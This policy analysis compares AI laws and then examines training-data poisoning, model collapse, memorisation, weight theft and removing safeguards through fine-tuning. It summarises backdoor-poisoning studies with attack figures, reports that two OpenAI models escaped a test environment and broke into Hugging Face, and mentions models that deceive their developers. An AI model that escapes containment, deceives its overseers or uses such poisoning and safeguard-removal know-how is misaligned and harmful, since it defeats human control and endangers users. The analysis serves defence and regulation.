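China's interim measures on generative AI have applied since 15 August 2023. They have no compute or revenue threshold, so a start-up with a small model has the same basic duties as a large technology company once it offers AI-generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. If the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the provider must also pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. Separate rules have required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025.

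The measures apply when a company offers a generative AI service to the public, but their duties also cover the training data. They do not apply to a company that uses generative AI only for its own staff.

Colorado's AI legislation regulates only use. Its 2024 law was the first broad AI statute in a US state, but it never took effect. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* recounts that the legislature first delayed the law's start from February to 30 June 2026 and that the law drew a federal legal challenge. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026.

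The original Colorado AI Act covered all "high-risk" AI systems and required companies to prevent algorithmic discrimination. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that its replacement drops this duty and covers only automated technology used for "consequential decisions". The new law also drops impact assessments, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act* adds that the law applies only if the technology materially influences the decision, and that it binds both developers and deployers.

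Colorado's new AI law mainly retains disclosure duties. Companies must be open about consequential decisions and explain adverse outcomes, such as a refused service or a materially worse price. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) describes this date as conditional on the state attorney general finishing the necessary rules by then.

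Drafting a note with the hospital's assistant would probably not count as a consequential decision. If an insurer used the same software, with the model unchanged, to decide whether to pay for treatment, that could count as one.

### What the federal government has done about state laws

Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models?* states that the US government does not currently regulate the development of frontier models. The government has mostly tried to limit regulation by the states. Under the legal doctrine of pre-emption, a valid federal law displaces conflicting state law.

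In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025. It directs agencies to challenge state laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order also requires the attorney general to set up a task force to bring such cases.

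An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so each challenge has to succeed in court. Until one does, companies must comply with SB 53 and prepare for the New York and Colorado laws. The order can still influence legislatures. Goodwin lists the administration's pressure among the concerns that led Colorado to rewrite its law.

A second order, in June 2026, addressed risk at the model level. It set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to share some frontier models with the government before release, so that officials can assess national security risks.

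### Bills in Congress

Congress has several proposals for frontier models, and they differ more over the states than over the level at which to regulate.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. It borrowed most of its duties for developers from the state laws. In return, the draft would bar states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, though they could still regulate use and deployment, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that this could displace all three state frontier-model laws.

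Under the draft, a state law's validity would have depended on whether it regulated the model or its deployment. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that this test would be hard to apply. A state law about how companies offer chatbots would probably survive, but if it also required a company to change how it trains or tests the underlying model, a court would have to decide whether the law regulated development.

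LawAI, a legal think tank, said the draft was the best attempt so far at a federal framework, but that Congress should not pass it without narrower pre-emption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill on 23 July 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and sorts developers by size, measured over the previous three years:

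| Tier | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Main additional duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework, with a yearly audit |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Assessment by a federally licensed organisation |

The bill also lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. An order could stop the model's development or restrict only certain users, purposes or means of access. The same power could therefore apply to the model itself or to its deployment, depending on the danger.

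This bill would pre-empt new state duties on developers concerning transparency, outside audits or incident reports, where these relate to catastrophic risk. States could still regulate deployers, protect children and set rules for their own purchases of AI. Rep. Lori Trahan's office says this change won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had objected to the June draft.

The main duties in the California, New York and Illinois laws clearly fall within the three subjects. It is less clear whether those laws would lose their force, because the bill bars states from enforcing requirements that impose "new" obligations, and California could argue that its obligations predate the bill. The sponsors evidently intend to replace the state laws, since Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) promises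 a uniform national standard in place of a patchwork of state laws. The bill's section on state laws has no three-year limit, unlike the one in the June draft. Colorado's law should survive because it does not address catastrophic risk.

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar are negotiating a separate bill, according to a Reuters report summarised in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Their draft would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and would let the government block a release. This would regulate the model more directly than any state law does. The bill would also override state AI laws, but the senators had not published a text by mid-September, so it is unclear how many.

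The latest proposal, by contrast, would let states go further than federal law. On 19 November 2026 Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would require frontier developers to have safety frameworks and report incidents, and would create an emergency power to stop dangerous models. Jacobs calls it "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

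Other federal bills concern services. The Future of Privacy Forum counts five major proposals on chatbots alone, and these would apply to anyone who offers a chatbot, regardless of the size of the underlying model.

This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists that bill as still in committee. Unless Congress acts within weeks, the New York law will take effect on 1 January with no federal law to displace it.

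### What a compute threshold misses

A compute threshold is easy to apply because a developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts. But compute is only an indirect measure of what a model can do, and developers keep finding ways to get the same capability with less compute.

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from the end of 2024, has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. It trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a tenth of the figure for Llama 3.1. DeepSeek-V3 still beat Llama 3.1 on most benchmarks in DeepSeek's own tests. EU law presumes systemic risk for Llama 3.1 but not for DeepSeek-V3, and the American laws cover neither model.

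A developer can make a small model more capable through distillation, which means training it on the output of a larger one. The small model gains much of what the larger model learned, though its own training may use little compute. The FRONTIER Act addresses distillation only in an emergency. An emergency order against one model would extend to later models trained largely on its outputs, but it would bind only the original developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them. It would not cover an unrelated company that had distilled the model on its own.

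Laws differ in how easily officials can correct the threshold. In the EU, the Commission can lower it or designate an individual model. California's law provides for yearly recommendations on whether to update the definitions, but only the legislature can change them. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could only raise the threshold. The bill would require them to consider efficiency gains, but these gains are a reason to lower it, since they let a smaller training run produce the same capabilities.

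Revenue tests spare small firms the cost of compliance, but they also exempt a laboratory with billions from investors but no revenue yet. In California, such a laboratory would be an ordinary frontier developer, with no duty to publish a safety framework. The FRONTIER Act would exempt it too, despite having a spending test, because a company has to meet both the revenue and spending tests to count as large.

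Nor does any threshold in these laws take account of what an application authorises the model to do.

### What a use trigger misses

Rules triggered by a service or a decision avoid these problems because they apply to small models as well as large ones. But they apply only once a model is put to use in that way, and some of the most serious events happen before anyone outside the company has used the model.

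In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. No customer was using the models for the tests. China's measures exempt development work that a company does not offer to the public, and there was no consequential decision for Colorado's law to cover.

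The EU's rules for models also depend on release, because the Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. But the Commission's guidelines treat a model's life as starting with its main training run, so a maker that plans to sell a model in the EU must consider systemic risks from then on. A model that a company uses only internally can still fall outside the rules, provided it is not essential to a service for others and does not affect people's rights.

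California's law is better suited to such cases because training a model triggers it, and large developers' frameworks must cover internal use. But a company covered by a law may not have to report every event. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the state laws generally count an event as a critical safety incident only if actual harm occurs, such as death, injury or loss of property, though they also cover models that deceive their developers. A break-in that caused no such harm might not qualify. The FRONTIER Act would count any loss of control over a frontier model, even if nobody was hurt.

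Use triggers also come too late for decisions about training data, which the maker has already taken by the time a service opens.

### The laws side by side

The table shows the laws as they stand in December 2026. It leaves out the pending bills.

| Law | Trigger | Who bears the duty | What they must change or document | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Release of a general-purpose model; indicative threshold 10^23 FLOP | Model's maker | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data | 2 August 2025; older models by 2 August 2027 |
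| EU AI Act, systemic risk | More than 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the Commission | Model's maker | The model, its safeguards and its security | Same as above |
| EU AI Act, banned practices | A prohibited purpose or function | Provider and deployer | Must not sell or use the system | February 2025; latest ban 2 December 2026 |
| EU AI Act, transparency | Chatbots, synthetic content, deepfakes, emotion recognition | Provider and deployer | Notices, labels and machine-readable marks | 2 August 2026; marks on older systems by 2 December 2026 |
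| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Intended purpose, such as hiring or credit, or use in a regulated product | Mainly the system's provider; also the deployer | The product, its documentation and human oversight | 2 December 2027; regulated products 2 August 2028 |
| California SB 53 | Training with more than 10^26 operations; further duties above $500 million in revenue | Model's maker | Safety framework and reports | 1 January 2026 |
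| New York RAISE Act | Same thresholds as California | Model's maker | Safety framework and reports | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier models, on the pattern of California and New York | Model's maker | Safety framework, reports and independent audits | Enacted mid-2026 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act, safety duties | At least 10^26 FLOP, plus further conditions | AI business | Risk management across the life cycle | 22 January 2026 |
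| South Korea's AI Basic Act, other duties | Generative or high-impact AI | AI business | Notices, labels, human oversight | 22 January 2026 |
| China's interim measures | Offering generative AI to the public in mainland China | Service provider | Training data, output and the service | 15 August 2023 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Automated technology that materially influences a consequential decision | Developer and deployer | Disclosures about decisions and adverse outcomes | 1 January 2027, if the attorney general's rules are ready |

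## Poisoned, polluted and private training data

The first of the five groups of risk comes from training data. An attacker may plant harmful text in the data, the developer may train on text generated by other models, or the model may memorise something it should never repeat. In each case the fault ends up in the model's weights, where the organisation using the model can seldom find or remove it.

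### Poisoning

In data poisoning, an attacker plants text in a model's training data to teach the model something, often a backdoor. Model makers collect much of their data from public web pages, many of which let strangers add text, so the attacker doesn't need to break into the maker's computers.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker must control a fixed share of a model's training data, such as 0.1 percent. Larger models had seemed safer because that share of their data is an enormous amount of text. In this joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, the researchers trained models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, with about 20 tokens of text per weight. They added 100, 250 or 500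 poisoned documents to this text, which taught the model to produce gibberish after a certain phrase. For the two smallest sizes, they also tried half and double the amount of clean text. They ran each combination three times, training 72 models in all.

Models of every size learned the backdoor from 250 documents, but not from 100. For the largest model, 250 documents made up only 0.00016 percent of the training tokens. That model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet the backdoor worked about equally well in both. Similarly, when the team fine-tuned a small Llama model on poisoned examples, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

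Anthropic limits the finding to simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviour. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors survive realistic post-training, though further training on clean text slowly weakened one in a side experiment. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the result does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data.

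Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained agents of up to 4 billion weights with a backdoor that made them issue an attacker's command on the user's computer. The backdoor survived post-training on clean data. With 0.1 percent of the data poisoned, the largest agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7 percent of test prompts when the trigger was ordinary text in the user's request, and for 10.5 percent when it was a rare string. With only 2,500 poisoned documents and the rare string, the figure fell to 1.4 percent in a single run. Training a model to take a harmful action therefore seems to require much more poisoned data than training it to produce gibberish.

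The effect of poisoning can also depend on the number of clean examples. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) fine-tuned models to answer "Michael" in German. Among 100,000 clean examples, 500 poisoned ones were enough for one model, but 400 were not. Adding more clean examples weakened the effect of 500 poisoned ones, while the effect of 1,500 stayed strong even among 400,000 clean examples. So dilution can protect a model when the attacker has barely enough poisoned examples, but not when the attacker has many more than needed.

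An attacker must also get the text past the maker's filters. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chances for comments on web pages. They found comments on 3.4 percent of the pages they sampled. Text extraction kept 71.9 percent of the planted comments, and 5.5 percent of those passed the filters:

chance of reaching the training data ≈ 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

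At that rate, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the data, which software could automate. The researchers simulated the comments and used the filters of one open dataset, so the odds at a commercial laboratory may differ.

Graf and colleagues trained small models on text that favoured one company over a rival. The models picked up the preference, but in the two largest, less than 15 percent of the effect remained after instruction tuning. Hu and colleagues, however, found that their backdoor grew stronger with model size. A maker therefore can't judge how vulnerable its model is from size alone.

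Poison can also make a model worse at everything, and here the share of bad text does matter. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse models became at predicting clean text, and found approximately this relationship:

loss of quality ≈ C × (poisoned share)^a

The values of C and a depend on the model's size and the length of training. An attacker would therefore need much more text to ruin a whole model than to create a backdoor.

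A deployer would probably notice a ruined model but not a backdoor. In the study by Hu and colleagues, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 percent on standard benchmarks, and a clean one scored 58.3 percent. On prompts without the trigger, poisoned models issued the command in at most 0.06 percent of attempts. A hospital could test its note-taking assistant for months without using the trigger.

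Scanners for backdoors exist, but most deployers cannot use them. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that a Microsoft scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The scanner works mainly on fixed trigger phrases and needs the model's weights, which a customer with only API access does not have. Another method, described in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), found phrases similar to the trigger in a backdoored Llama model, but none of them activated the backdoor, so an investigator would have had a good clue but no proof.

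A deployer can limit the damage. Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's commands before they run and giving it as few permissions as possible. These measures work whatever the trigger is, but they don't stop the agent from giving bad advice.

### Training on other models' output

The Berryville Institute ranked recursive pollution as the most serious risk of language models in 2024. Gary McGraw told Farrow that any collection of web text made after 2021 was suspect. He feared model collapse, which Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, define as the decline of generative models as developers train them on more and more machine-made data. Unlike poisoning, model collapse can happen without anyone intending it.

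When models are trained on other models' output, rare cases disappear from the data first. Suppose one clinical note in 10,000 mentions a certain disease, and a model that has learned this rate exactly writes 10,000 new notes. The chance that none of them mentions the disease is 0.9999^10,000, or about 37 percent. If that happens, a model trained only on the new notes cannot learn that the disease exists, and neither can any model trained only on its output.

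Xie and Hu describe each round of training data as a mixture:

training data = (1 − λ) × human text + λ × model output

If λ is 1 in every round, the models eventually produce the same output over and over. If λ stays low enough, quality can remain stable, but the safe level depends on the task.

The experiments support the mechanism more than they support McGraw's alarm. In *Epidemiology of Model Collapse*, Wang (2026) trained chains of GPT-2 models on one another's text, and a measure of word-pair variety fell from 0.68 to 0.38. The share of synthetic text mattered most, and mixing the output of several models helped little or not at all. But GPT-2 is a small model from 2019, and commercial developers do not train in a closed loop, since they still have older human text and can choose which synthetic text to add.

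*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) is closer to that practice. One round of training on a mixture of natural text and model-rephrased web text caused no visible decline. Textbook-style synthetic text often did harm, even when most of the mixture was natural. The paper also notes a large gap between the forecasts of collapse and the progress developers have made with synthetic data. Xie and Hu warn that even a small share of synthetic data can start a collapse. Their warning is hard to reconcile with these results unless the harm is confined to rare cases, which is possible because average scores can hide such losses.

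A hospital would struggle to recognise this fault. It might see that the assistant handles rare conditions badly, but it cannot compare the assistant with an otherwise identical model trained without synthetic text. According to *SynthSentry* (2026), existing remedies require control of the training, knowledge of which model wrote the text, or labels for the data. A deployer usually has none of these. It can let the assistant search a reference work on rare diseases, which supplies missing facts but does not repair the model.

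### Memorised text

*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) distinguishes memorisation from extraction, which people often confuse. Memorisation means that the weights hold a piece of training text in some form, and extraction means that the model reproduces it. Researchers usually prove memorisation through extraction, and the accepted minimum is a match of 50 tokens, or about 37 words, because a shorter match could be a coincidence.

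The distinction affects how much a study can prove. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reported that fine-tuned commercial models could reproduce up to 85 to 90 percent of some copyrighted books. Cooper objects that this figure counted matches as short as five words, and that the prompts contained detailed summaries that could give away the text. Cooper accepts that the longest passages, some of them hundreds of words long, are real extractions, and thinks fine-tuning could plausibly reveal much more memorised text.

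Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, used a stricter measure. In August and September 2025 they asked four commercial models to continue the opening of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and compared the output with the book:

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Had to defeat safeguards first |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
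| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

These were the best results for a very famous book. Across eleven copyrighted books, most experiments recovered 10 percent or less.

Medical records, unlike famous books, are unlikely to be copied across the web. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang note that models are most likely to reveal text that is rare, duplicated or over-represented in the data. An unusual string, such as a phone number, could therefore be at risk if it is copied onto several pages. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered names, phone numbers and email addresses from GPT-2. The book experiments show that newer models can still reveal training text, but not how often those models reveal facts about private people.

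A hospital that uses a supplier's model does not know whose details the model memorised, and it cannot search the weights for a name. It can filter out anything that looks like a phone number, but no filter can detect that a sentence about a stranger is both true and private. The model's maker can do more by removing duplicates and personal details from the data before training.

### What the rules demand

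Four sets of rules deal directly with training data, and they differ in whether they require good data or only a description of it.

| Rule | Poisoned text | Machine-written text | Private text | Could a backdoored model comply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU training summary | Maker lists main sources | Maker describes synthetic data it had made | Maker says whether it used its users' data | Yes |
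| California AB 2013 | Developer describes sources and cleaning | Developer says whether it used synthetic data | Developer says whether data include personal information | Yes |
| China's GB/T 45654-2025 | Provider samples data and inspects model for backdoors | No specific limit | Provider needs consent | Yes, if inspection misses the backdoor |
| EU data protection law | Covered only where personal data are involved | Covered only where personal data are involved | Maker needs a legal basis | Yes |

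### Disclosure in the EU and California

The EU AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission issued a template for the summary in July 2025. Makers give the approximate amount of data, name large public datasets, and describe licensed, scraped, user and synthetic data. For scraped data, they list the top 10 percent of internet domains by the amount of content taken, though smaller companies may list fewer. They also explain how they respected copyright holders' opt-outs and removed illegal content.

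The template helps publishers find out whether a maker used their work, but it is much less useful for finding poisoned data. If an attacker plants 250 comments on 250 obscure websites, most of those sites will not be among the top 10 percent, and a domain name doesn't reveal what a stranger wrote there. A maker could complete every field truthfully and still sell a model with a backdoor. The entry for synthetic data covers only text that the maker generated or ordered, so machine-written text that other people posted online counts as ordinary scraped data.

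The AI Office can ask for fuller documentation, including where the data came from and how the maker looked for unsuitable sources. This lets officials question a careless maker, but the Act sets no quality standard for a general-purpose model's training data. For high-risk systems, the Act requires training data to be relevant, representative and as free of errors as possible, and it lists data poisoning among the attacks they must withstand. Those duties start in December 2027 at the earliest. A developer that builds such a system on another company's model will struggle to vouch for training data it has never seen.

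California's AB 2013, which has applied since 1 January 2026, covers generative AI systems released since 2022. It applies more readily than the EU's rules to companies that fine-tune someone else's model. The developer must post a high-level summary of its datasets on its website. It must disclose their sources or owners, whether it bought or licensed them, how it cleaned them, whether they contain copyrighted material or personal information, and whether it used synthetic data.

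The law doesn't require a developer that answers "yes" to all of these to change anything. A "no" may also mislead, because the law borrows its definition of personal information from California's privacy act, which excludes much publicly available information. A developer that scraped people's names from public pages might not have to mention them.

Both laws require something like the ingredients label that McGraw asked for, though neither requires his exact list of everything a vendor scraped. Graf and colleagues point out that publishing data sources and filtering tools could help attackers plan better attacks. Batzolis and colleagues add that someone could falsify records of where data came from to hide poisoned data. A confidential list for regulators would avoid the first problem, but customers could not use it to compare models.

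### China's sampling standard

The Chinese standard GB/T 45654-2025 bars providers from using a data source if more than 5 percent of a sample is illegal or "unhealthy", and requires them to check the data again after collection. It goes further than the two disclosure laws, which don't forbid the use of any source. The standard is formally voluntary, but companies follow it when they file a public service with regulators.

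The standard therefore requires clean data, but it targets content that Chinese rules prohibit or discourage, such as political or obscene material, which a poisoned document need not contain. The threshold is also about 31,000 times the share of poisoned data that was enough to poison the 13-billion-parameter model in the study by Souly and colleagues.

Random sampling would almost certainly miss so little poison. The 2024 technical document on which the standard builds asks people to review at least 4,000 random items, of which 96 percent must pass. The 13-billion-weight model trained on about 260 billion tokens. If ordinary documents were as long as the poisoned ones, about 1,680 tokens each, there would be some 155 million of them. The chance that a sample of 4,000 contains even one of the 250 poisoned documents is then about 0.6 percent:

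4,000 × 250 ÷ 155,000,000 ≈ 0.006

The duty to inspect the model regularly for backdoors addresses poisoning more directly, and neither disclosure law has an equivalent. The scanners it depends on still miss some triggers, which limits its value. Inspection also requires access to the weights, which a service built on a rented model may not have.

The standard requires providers to get consent before training on personal information. If they followed this rule strictly, a model would have little private text to memorise without permission. But it is hard to see how a company could get consent from everyone named on billions of web pages.

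### Personal data inside a model

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies whenever an organisation uses personal data, so it can bind both a model's maker and its deployer. Whether it applies to the model's weights is disputed. In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority argued that language models do not store personal data, because training breaks text into tokens and keeps only the relationships between them. On that view, people have rights over the training data and the output but not over the model.

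The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, took a different view in Opinion 28/2024 that December. It considers a model trained on personal data anonymous only if the likelihood is insignificant both that someone could extract the data directly from the model and that a user could obtain them through queries, even by accident. Authorities have to decide this model by model.

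The extraction research supports the Board. If a model can reproduce most of a book, it is hard to argue that weights never store text, although most training text leaves no such copy. According to Ahmed and colleagues, a German court similarly held that memorised works inside a model can themselves be infringing copies, in a case that the music rights society GEMA brought against OpenAI. They noted in January 2026 that the ruling was under appeal.

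Under the Board's opinion, if a maker trained on personal data unlawfully, an authority can fine it, restrict the model, or order it to erase the data or even the whole model. A deployer should also assess whether the maker developed the model lawfully. None of the other three sets of rules would have a hospital look into the training data of a model it rents. In practice the hospital has to rely on what its supplier discloses. *AI Privacy Risks & Mitigations* (Barberá, 2025) offers guidance for developers and users of such systems. The Board commissioned the report, but it is not the Board's official position, and organisations may still need to do a formal impact assessment.

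Data protection law requires data to be lawful, but lawful data can still be harmful. An attacker can create a backdoor using training data that mentions no one, and a model with that backdoor would pass the Board's test. If the backdoor later made a hospital's AI assistant leak patient records, the GDPR's duty to keep personal data secure would apply to the hospital, which could be held responsible for a fault it had no way to find.

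### Labels on machine-written text

None of these rules limits how much machine-written text a maker may train on. A fixed limit would be hard to justify given the evidence on model collapse, since some machine-written text helps and the safe share varies. Rules on labelling AI output may do more good. Xie and Hu describe watermarks as a way for makers to recognise and filter out machine-written text. The machine-readable marks and labels that EU and Chinese rules now require could serve this purpose, though legislators wrote them mainly to protect the public from deception.

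In that case, a rule about services would improve the training data for later models, but only partly, because text from before these rules has no marks and people can remove marks by paraphrasing.

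## Theft, open release and later modification of model weights

A developer that carefully cleans its training data can still lose control of the finished model, because the weights are files that someone can copy. At two bytes per weight, a model with a trillion weights is about two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

When a customer uses a model through an API, each request passes through the developer's software. That software checks the account, adds standing instructions, and keeps a record, and it can block the request or the answer. Someone who has the weights can run the model on other computers without that software, so the developer cannot see their requests or cut off their access.

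A copy of a model's weights keeps only the safeguards that were trained into them. These are mostly refusals learned in post-training, and further training can remove them because it adjusts the same weights. Whoever holds the copy collects examples of harmful requests with helpful answers and trains the model to imitate them. The examples need not contain much expertise, because the model already learned about subjects like chemistry and programming in pre-training and only has to learn to answer.

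*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) reviews research showing that fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards cheaply while leaving most of its abilities intact. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service to undo GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals with ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents and without ever holding the weights. Williams and colleagues note that harmless, commonly used datasets can weaken safeguards too. The developer of the hospital's note-taking assistant could therefore damage the model's safeguards by fine-tuning it on ordinary clinical notes, and might not notice.

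Theft, open release and modification can all leave a capable model without its safeguards, but who can prevent them varies. Preventing theft depends on the maker's security, and the maker decides whether to release the weights openly. Modification is up to whoever does the further training, although a maker that offers fine-tuning only through an API can inspect the training examples and close a user's account. Prompts that defeat safeguards without changing the weights are a separate problem.

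### Duties to prevent theft

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires makers of models with systemic risk to ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, but does not define "adequate". According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the aim is to prevent theft, misuse or widespread consequences of malfunction.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which companies may follow to show that they comply, is more specific. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a company that signs the code first sets a "Security Goal" naming the attackers it intends to keep out. It then takes measures against them, including these:

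- It keeps a register of every device and location that stores the weights.
- It encrypts the weights in storage and in transit, and decrypts them only into temporary memory.
- It limits which people and programs can reach the weights, and reviews their access at least every six months.
- It limits how fast data can leave through the interfaces to the weights, which makes it harder to copy out terabytes unnoticed.
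- It checks the backgrounds of staff who could read or change the weights.
- It runs models in isolated environments so that a model cannot copy out its own weights.

A company may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would come under these rules.

The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires a company to send the AI Office an initial report within five days of learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights.

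California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework describing the cybersecurity practices they use to protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. The law sets no minimum level of security, and developers may remove details that would help an attacker. SB 53 counts the theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. A company that discovered a theft that had caused neither would therefore have to tell the AI Office if it had signed the EU code, but might not have to tell California.

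### How much security is enough

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research institute RAND, defines five security levels that can be used to judge these duties. Each level is defined by the strongest attack it should usually stop.

| Level | Attacker | Approximate resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
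| 3 | Criminal syndicate or insider | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state hacking organisation, in a standard operation | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states, in a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

Neither the EU nor California requires a particular RAND security level. The EU code comes closer, because the Security Goal must cover outside attackers who do not work for a state, insiders, and "other expected threat actors". The first two correspond roughly to RAND's third level. A company has to aim for the fourth only if it expects a foreign intelligence service to try to steal its model. That seems reasonable to expect for the most capable models, but the code initially leaves the judgement to the company.

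The code also requires each company to explain to the AI Office how far its security matches relevant standards or guidance, and gives the RAND report as an example. Officials can therefore challenge a weak security goal. In California, a company could comply by accurately describing defences at RAND's second level and implementing them.

The practical effect of the EU duty will depend on how the AI Office uses its powers. The office has mainly relied on technical discussions with companies and expects to use formal powers when those discussions are not enough, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. This approach suits security because officials cannot easily judge it from documents, but it gives outsiders little evidence of what the companies have changed.

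The code exempts a model from all of the code's security measures if the model is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. A thief would gain little by stealing such a model. But each stronger open release exempts more closed models, and the code's exemption does not name a test for comparing models. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot reported that its open model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 percent on a test of coding agents, compared with 58.2 percent for OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra. If that test alone determined which models were exempt, the code would no longer require OpenAI to protect GPT-6 Astra, regardless of what the model could do in biology or persuasion.

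### Open release and the EU exemption

A company that publishes its weights gives up the control that these security measures protect, so the important decision comes before release. The code's measures apply only until the weights are available for download, and California's requirement covers only unreleased weights.

Under the code, a company may release a model only if it has judged the systemic risks acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable or soon will be, the company must act, for instance by restricting or recalling the model, but it cannot recall weights that others have already downloaded. The code also requires safeguards to withstand attempts to remove them by fine-tuning, taking into account how the company releases the model. Read strictly, this requirement is hard for open models to meet, because fine-tuning can remove learned refusals. The company would have to show either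 that the model is acceptably safe without refusals or that it has a safeguard that withstands fine-tuning.

The EU's open-source exemption applies only to models below the systemic-risk tier. It removes the two documentation duties and, for makers based outside the EU, the duty to appoint a representative there. Makers must still have a copyright policy and provide a training-data summary, because published weights reveal little about the training data or how the maker handled copyright.

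The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) also require the licence to let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. The maker must publish the weights along with information about the model's architecture and use. A licence does not qualify if it limits the model to research, requires a separate licence for certain commercial uses, or adds conditions once a product has many users. A qualifying licence may still include proportionate safety terms that restrict uses posing a significant risk to the public.

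Many well-known "open" models do not meet these conditions. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission. The largest Llama 3.1 model also fails a second condition because it is above the compute threshold for systemic risk. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* describes the licence of Moonshot's earlier model as restrictive too.

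For an eligible model below the systemic-risk tier, the exemption removes documentation duties but does not change the danger of open release. The provider of a closed model of the same size would also have no duty under Article 55 to secure its weights. Without the documentation, a downstream developer may have to test the model to find out how it behaves.

### Removing dangerous material before training

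Refusals are easy to remove because the dangerous knowledge they withhold is still in the weights. If the developer removes dangerous material from the training data, the model never acquires that knowledge, and an attacker has to supply the material and train the model on it.

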